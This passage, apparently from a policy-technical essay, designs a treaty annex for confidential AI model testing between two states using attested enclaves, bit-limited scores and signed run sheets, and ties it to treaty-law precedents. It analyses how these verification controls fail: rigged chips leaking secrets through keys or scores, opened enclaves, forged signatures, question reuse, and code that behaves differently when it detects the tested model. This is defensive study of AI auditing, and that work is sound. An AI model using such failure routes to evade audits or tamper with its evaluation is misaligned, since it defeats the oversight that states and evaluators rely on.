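| 2. T and M to each other | `sign((2, R), kT)` and `sign((2, R), kM)` | The other state's signature, and every entry on the sheet |
| 3. E to M and T | `sign((3, h, R, pkE), skC)` | The chip's signature, the agreed `h` and the agreed `R` |
| 4. M to E | `aenc((4, R, w, s), pkE)` | E computes `hash(w, s)` and compares it with `c` |
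| 5. T to E | `aenc((5, R, q, t), pkE)` | E computes `hash(q, t)` and compares it with `d` |
| 6. E to M and T | `sign((6, h, R, r), skC)` | The chip's signature, `h` and `R`, and that the result `r` has at most `k` bits |

`kM` and `kT` are the states' own signing keys. T signs first in step 2 because it supplies `d`. In steps 3 and 6, the chip measures the loaded code and fills in the first `h` itself. If the chip signed only `R`, another program could copy a sheet with the right fingerprint and pass as the agreed code.

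M can no longer present a score for gardening questions as the result of T's test, because the signed result includes `d` and M cannot find other questions that match it. Numbering the signed messages stops M from presenting one as another. M also cannot run the test repeatedly and keep the best score, because T encrypts its questions to a single enclave, which runs the test once and then erases both secrets and its private key. If the AI model needs random choices, E derives them from `hash(s, t)`, which neither state can control.

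M can still hold back a bad result and blame a power failure. T cannot tell this from a real power failure, so the annex should count any run that reaches step 5 as used, whether or not a result arrives.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that an attestation report usually includes a random number from whoever requested it, so that no one can pass off an old report as new. Here the run sheet serves that purpose, because `s` and `t` change its hashes every time. Steps 3 to 6 closely follow *Attestable Audits*, in which both parties upload encrypted files and the enclave releases a single aggregate result. This annex adds the signed run sheet, which would help M and T settle disputes later.

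### What a limit of k bits does

A result of `k` bits has at most 2^`k` possible values, and that limits how much T can learn from it. Suppose T's best guess at one of M's secrets has a chance `p` of being right before the test. Afterwards, T can choose a different guess for each possible result. The chance that a particular result appears and T's guess for it is right is at most `p`, so in total

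`chance after the test <= 2^k × p`

For example, T may know that M trained its model on one of 16 secret collections of documents, all equally likely. T's chance of guessing the right one is 1 in 16. A pass-or-fail result, with `k = 1`, can raise that chance to at most 1 in 8. A four-bit result could identify the collection with certainty if T designed its questions well. The limit protects long secrets much better, since even a ten-bit score can raise the chance of guessing a 256-bit key from 2^-256 to at most 2^-246.

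M also learns from the result. It could submit a series of models, each trained on a different branch of biology, and see which scores best. A ten-bit score would reveal small differences that a pass-or-fail result would mostly hide. Both states therefore have a reason to keep `k` small, although a small `k` gives T less detail than it might want.

The annex also has to limit the total number of bits released over many runs. One hundred runs at ten bits each could carry 1,000 bits, enough for three 256-bit keys. If E can finish in any of 1,024 different seconds and T can see which, the delay can carry another ten bits. M's equipment should therefore hold every result until a fixed time.

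### Four properties

In the formulas below, `~T` means that T cannot tell two runs apart, and `~M` means the same for M.

Secrecy of the model means that T learns nothing about the weights except the score. Any two models with the same score must look the same to T:

`score(w1, q) = score(w2, q) ==> run(w1, q) ~T run(w2, q)`

Secrecy of the questions gives T the same protection against M:

`score(w, q1) = score(w, q2) ==> run(w, q1) ~M run(w, q2)`

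Integrity of the result means that if a state accepts a result, the agreed code computed it, once, from the model and questions on the sheet. `X` stands for either state:

`inj-event(acceptsX(R, r)) ==> inj-event(ran(R, w, q, r))`

Agreement on the inputs means that if anyone can produce a complete record of a run, both states approved its sheet. A complete record is a sheet with both signatures and a signed result:

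`event(record(R, r)) ==> event(approvesM(R)) and event(approvesT(R))`

### Five switches and 128 verdicts

Five switches cover the main ways someone could undermine the protocol. Each can be on or off, as in the 5G studies, so there are 2^5 = 32 combinations and, with four properties for each, 128 verdicts. The table gives the verdicts with one switch on at a time.

| Switch | Model secrecy | Question secrecy | Integrity | Agreement |
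|---|---|---|---|---|
| `leak`: either state can use the chip's signing key | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| `open`: M can read and change the enclave's memory | Holds | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| `rigged`: the chip's maker has built it to serve T | Fails | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| `forgeM`: T can forge M's signature | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| `forgeT`: M can forge T's signature | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |

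With `leak` on, M can obtain the questions with a false attestation, as in the three-message protocol. T can obtain the weights in the same way if it can get a false message to M. Either state can also sign a false score. Agreement still holds because neither state can use the chip's key to forge a government's signature on the sheet.

With `rigged` on, the chip can replace the score with part of a secret, `k` bits at a time. It can also hide data in `pkE`, which looks random anyway. In its first run, the chip picks `pkE` before it has the weights, but in later runs it can use `pkE` to hide data stored from earlier runs, and the `k`-bit limit does not apply to `pkE`.

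With `forgeT` on, M can fill in a sheet that T never approved, run harmless questions and show the world a genuine result with T's forged signature. T can detect the forgery by comparing the sheet with its own records, but other governments may be fooled.

The remaining verdicts follow from these by the same shortcut as in the 5G example. A property fails in every combination that includes a switch marked "Fails" in its column, and one proof with all the other switches on covers the remaining combinations. For the secrecy of the questions, the other switches are `rigged`, `forgeM` and `forgeT`. T sends `q` only after checking the chip's signature on the agreed code and on T's own sheet. With `leak` off, only a chip running that code could have made the signature, and with `open` off, M cannot reach the private key inside the chip. M therefore learns only the score, and the property holds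 in all 2^3 = 8 combinations of those three switches.

| Property | Holds in | Fails in |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of the model | 8 | 24 |
| Secrecy of the questions | 8 | 24 |
| Integrity of the result | 4 | 28 |
| Agreement on the inputs | 8 | 24 |
| Total | 28 | 100 |

Four proofs and nine attacks would be enough to confirm all 128 verdicts. The total of 100 failures counts unlikely combinations the same as likely ones, so it does not measure risk. It is also based on the assumption that only T can use a rigged chip's hidden functions. If M discovered them, the engineers would have to turn `open` on as well.

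### Where M and T would disagree

If the chip comes from a company in T's country, M will want the threat model to include `rigged`. T will want it to include `open`, because M owns the building. With both switches on, the only property that still holds is agreement on the inputs, so the two states cannot rely on this protocol if each insists on its worst case.

They could settle this by trading physical access for control of the output. M could let T's guards stay with the machine from the moment both sides seal it until E has erased its memory, which would give T a reason to accept a text with `open` off. In return, T could let M put a simple device of its own on the enclave's output line, which would pass only messages of the agreed length at the agreed time. The annex would also require a signature scheme with exactly one valid signature for each message, to rule out a subliminal channel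 in the signatures.

That would leave a rigged chip with two ways to leak, the score and `pkE`. The limit on bits restricts how much the score can leak. M could prevent leaks through `pkE` by insisting on an unused chip for every run, though this would be expensive with a large model. A rigged chip could also report a false failing score, so M might ask for the right to repeat a failed test on a machine from another maker.

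If M cares most about protecting its weights, it would do better to keep the second machine for disputed results than to use both for every test. Suppose each machine has an independent 5% chance of being rigged. If the states accept only results on which both machines agree, a false result requires both to be rigged, which has a 0.25% chance. But a leak requires only one rigged machine, and the chance that at least one is rigged is 9.75%.

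### The clauses

In substance, the annex could contain these rules:

1. The annex consists of the files on an attached list, which gives each file's name, date and fingerprint. Experts appointed by each government sign the list.
2. M registers the hash of every model file that it may have to submit. If E can run only a compressed version, E makes that version itself from the registered file.
3. Each state names the protocol verifier and proof checker that it will use, with their exact versions. Either state may also use other tools without naming them.
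4. A property counts as proved only when both states' tools have proved it. If one state reports an attack, the property counts as broken until engineers find a step that the formal specification forbids. The results table records an unfinished check as "no answer", and the two governments decide whether to test anyway.
5. Either state may suspend testing at once if it finds a flaw. It must describe the flaw to the other state within seven days, or testing resumes.
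6. A commission of experts may approve a new protocol model if both states' tools prove every property under the existing threat model. Changes to the properties, the switches, `k` or the number of runs need the consent of both governments.

The second clause matters because "the model" may exist in several forms. Developers often compress large models by storing each weight with fewer digits. *Attestable Audits* includes a protocol in which the enclave does the compression, so a developer can use the full model while others accept a test of the compressed version as an approximation. T would still need to know how much ability the compression removes. T may also ask whether the tested model is the one in use. The same design lets an enclave later sign a user's question and the model's answer together with the audit result, which links that answer to the tested model.

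The fourth clause is cautious because a false alarm from one tool can stop the tests for a while, but an undetected flaw could expose either state's secret. The seven-day limit in the fifth clause keeps M from avoiding an awkward test indefinitely by claiming to have found a flaw. M could still make a new claim every week, so the states would still need the backup protocol.

M and T have to write their own rule for suspension because the general one is too slow. Under the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a state that wants to suspend a treaty on one of the convention's own grounds must normally give the other parties at least three months to object, except in cases of special urgency. But the convention also allows suspension under a treaty's own provisions, so the two states can agree on a faster procedure.

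### Which text prevails

The annex would contain a formal specification and prose in both states' languages. Under Article 31 of the convention, an interpreter reads a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The context includes the annexes. A term has a special meaning if the parties intended one, so M and T should define words such as "secret" by referring to the formulas. Article 32 lets an interpreter consult the preparatory work if the text is ambiguous or leads to an absurd result, so M and T should keep their example runs and the versions they rejected.

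Under Article 33, a treaty's text is equally authoritative in each authenticated language unless the parties agree that one text prevails. The convention does not mention formal languages, so M and T would have to state the formal specification's status explicitly. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) describes a practice they could follow, in which states choose a third language to settle disagreements. For example, a 1957 treaty between Japan and Ethiopia made the French text decisive if the versions diverged. A formal language could serve the same purpose, since it belongs to neither state.

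The prose and the formal specification could conflict. The prose forbids T to use the same questions twice, and the formal specification implements this by having M refuse any sheet whose `d` has appeared before. But `d` also depends on the random number `t`. If T submits its old questions with a new `t`, M sees a new `d` and signs, and T gets a second score. M discovers this a year later, when T publishes the questions.

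T has passed every check in the formal specification but has plainly broken the prose rule. If both texts have equal authority, Article 33 requires the meaning that best reconciles them in light of the treaty's purpose. The prose rule was meant to limit what T could learn, so M would probably win. If the formal text prevails, T wins, though M could still argue that an interpreter must try to reconcile the texts before applying the one that prevails. The International Law Commission found that tribunals had handled this differently, and it left the question to each treaty's parties.

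One reason to let the formal text prevail is that the proofs apply to it. Another is that both states can run it to find out in advance whether a step is allowed. Prose also leaves more room for argument after an unwelcome result. If T changes one comma, for example, M could claim after a damaging score that the questions are still the same, and after a flattering score that they are different.

But giving the formal text priority makes its errors binding. The International Court of Justice (1962) decided a similar conflict, between a treaty clause and a map, over the temple of Preah Vihear. In 1904 Siam (now Thailand) and France, which then ran Cambodia's foreign relations, agreed that their border in the area would follow the watershed. Siam entrusted the mapping to French officers and in 1908 received maps that put the temple in Cambodia. Thailand later argued that the true watershed put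 the temple on its side.

The court awarded the temple to Cambodia by nine votes to three. It held that both governments had accepted the map, so the map's line prevailed over the clause wherever the two differed, and it did not decide where the watershed was. In an individual opinion published by the International Court of Justice, a judge disagreed, holding that the clause was the legal title and the map only its physical implementation, which could contain errors. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Moreno Quintana* objects that the map had no date and no signature from authorised experts. The first clause of the annex would at least prevent that objection.

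The court stressed that states draw borders to achieve stability and finality. That reasoning would not carry over to M and T, because a software protocol needs repairs. The court's reasoning about conduct fits them better. Thailand's own survey in 1934–35 found that the border on the map did not follow the watershed, yet Thailand went on using maps that showed the temple in Cambodia and did not question the border there until 1958. A state that finds a flaw in the formal specification and says nothing could weaken its position in the same way.

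Thailand also claimed that only minor officials with no knowledge of mapmaking had seen the maps. The court found that ministers and members of the border commission had seen them, and added that if Siam had shown them only to minor officials, it had done so at its own risk. A minister who signs formulas that nobody in the government understands takes a similar risk. Each state therefore needs its own experts, who can use the example runs to show officials what they are agreeing to.

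M and T could agree that the formal specification governs whether a past run was valid, and that the prose governs whether the specification needs repair. T's second score would then stand, and T would not be in breach. M could suspend testing until the experts closed the gap, and have the extra bits deducted from T's allowance. M might find this unfair, but it had the specification before the test and could have looked for the gap itself.

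### Errors in the annex

Some mistakes are too serious to repair. Under Article 48, a state may invoke an error to invalidate its consent if the error concerns a fact or situation that it assumed existed when it made the treaty, and that was an essential basis of its consent. For example, T would have a strong case if the chip's signing key had already leaked when the states signed, and T believed the key was secret and would not have agreed otherwise. Article 48 would not apply if the key leaked a year later.

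A logical flaw in the protocol is harder to classify. The states' belief that the protocol kept the questions secret was false from the start, but a court might not treat a mistake about a protocol's logic as an error of fact. According to the International Law Commission, almost all recorded cases concerned geographical errors, most of them in maps.

A state cannot rely on Article 48 if it contributed to the error, or if the circumstances put it on notice of a possible error. In the temple case, the court had also excluded errors that the state could have avoided. The International Law Commission left out that exclusion because the rule would then rarely apply. The omission helps T, since a better verifier could have found almost any flaw. But a "no answer" in the results table might well put both states on notice. A state can also lose its right to invoke an error if it learns the facts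 and carries on. The annex should therefore allow testing to continue during a repair without loss of rights.

Article 79 covers mistakes in the wording, such as `>` for `<`. If both states agree that the text contains an error, their representatives can initial a correction. If they disagree, the International Law Commission treats the dispute as one about mistake, under the rule that became Article 48. A state that benefits from an error can therefore block a quick correction by insisting that the wording was intentional.

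A corrected text replaces the faulty one from the beginning, unless the states decide otherwise. Under this default, if the experts add a missing check in March, January's tests will appear to have violated a rule that nobody could have followed at the time. The annex should instead give every correction a starting date and keep the old version with the records of the tests that used it.

### Opened chips and faulty code

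The verdict table shows that M can defeat both question secrecy and integrity by opening the chip (`open`), but the protocol limits how long T has to worry about this. E creates its private key for a single run and then erases it, so M gains nothing by recording message 5 and opening the chip a month later. A later leak of the chip's signing key would not expose old questions either. T's guards therefore only have to protect the machine from sealing to erasure. If T does not trust them to do that, it should not accept the results, whatever the proofs show. After a suspected breach, T can also write new questions, whereas M cannot easily replace stolen weights.

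A large model makes the guards' job harder because it runs on many chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that trusted output from a single chip might not give auditors enough information. If a test needs eight chips, and each signing key has an independent 1% chance of having leaked, the chance that at least one key has leaked is 7.7%. Each switch would have to cover every chip that handles a secret or signs a message.

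The fingerprint `h` shows that E runs the agreed code, but not that the code meets the formal specification. Most of the code runs the AI model, and only a small part handles keys and messages. Engineers can isolate the large part in a sandbox, where it receives `w` and `q` and can return only `k` bits. A fault there could produce a false score or leak up to `k` bits, but it could not leak more unless the sandbox also failed. The secrecy of both inputs would therefore depend mainly on the small part.

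That part might run on separate hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* considers moving trusted functions to a component outside the AI chip, which would create a clear boundary without affecting the chip's speed. M and T could each write their own version of the small program, send both versions thousands of valid and invalid messages, and compare the replies with the formal specification. Testing cannot cover every sequence of messages, but a program of a few thousand lines may be small enough for a proof about the code itself.

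Integrity still depends on the large part. Before each secret test, the states could run a public model on public questions and compare the score with the one each calculated at home. This would catch ordinary faults but not code written to behave differently when it detects M's model, so T's engineers would also have to read the code that runs the model and calculates the score.
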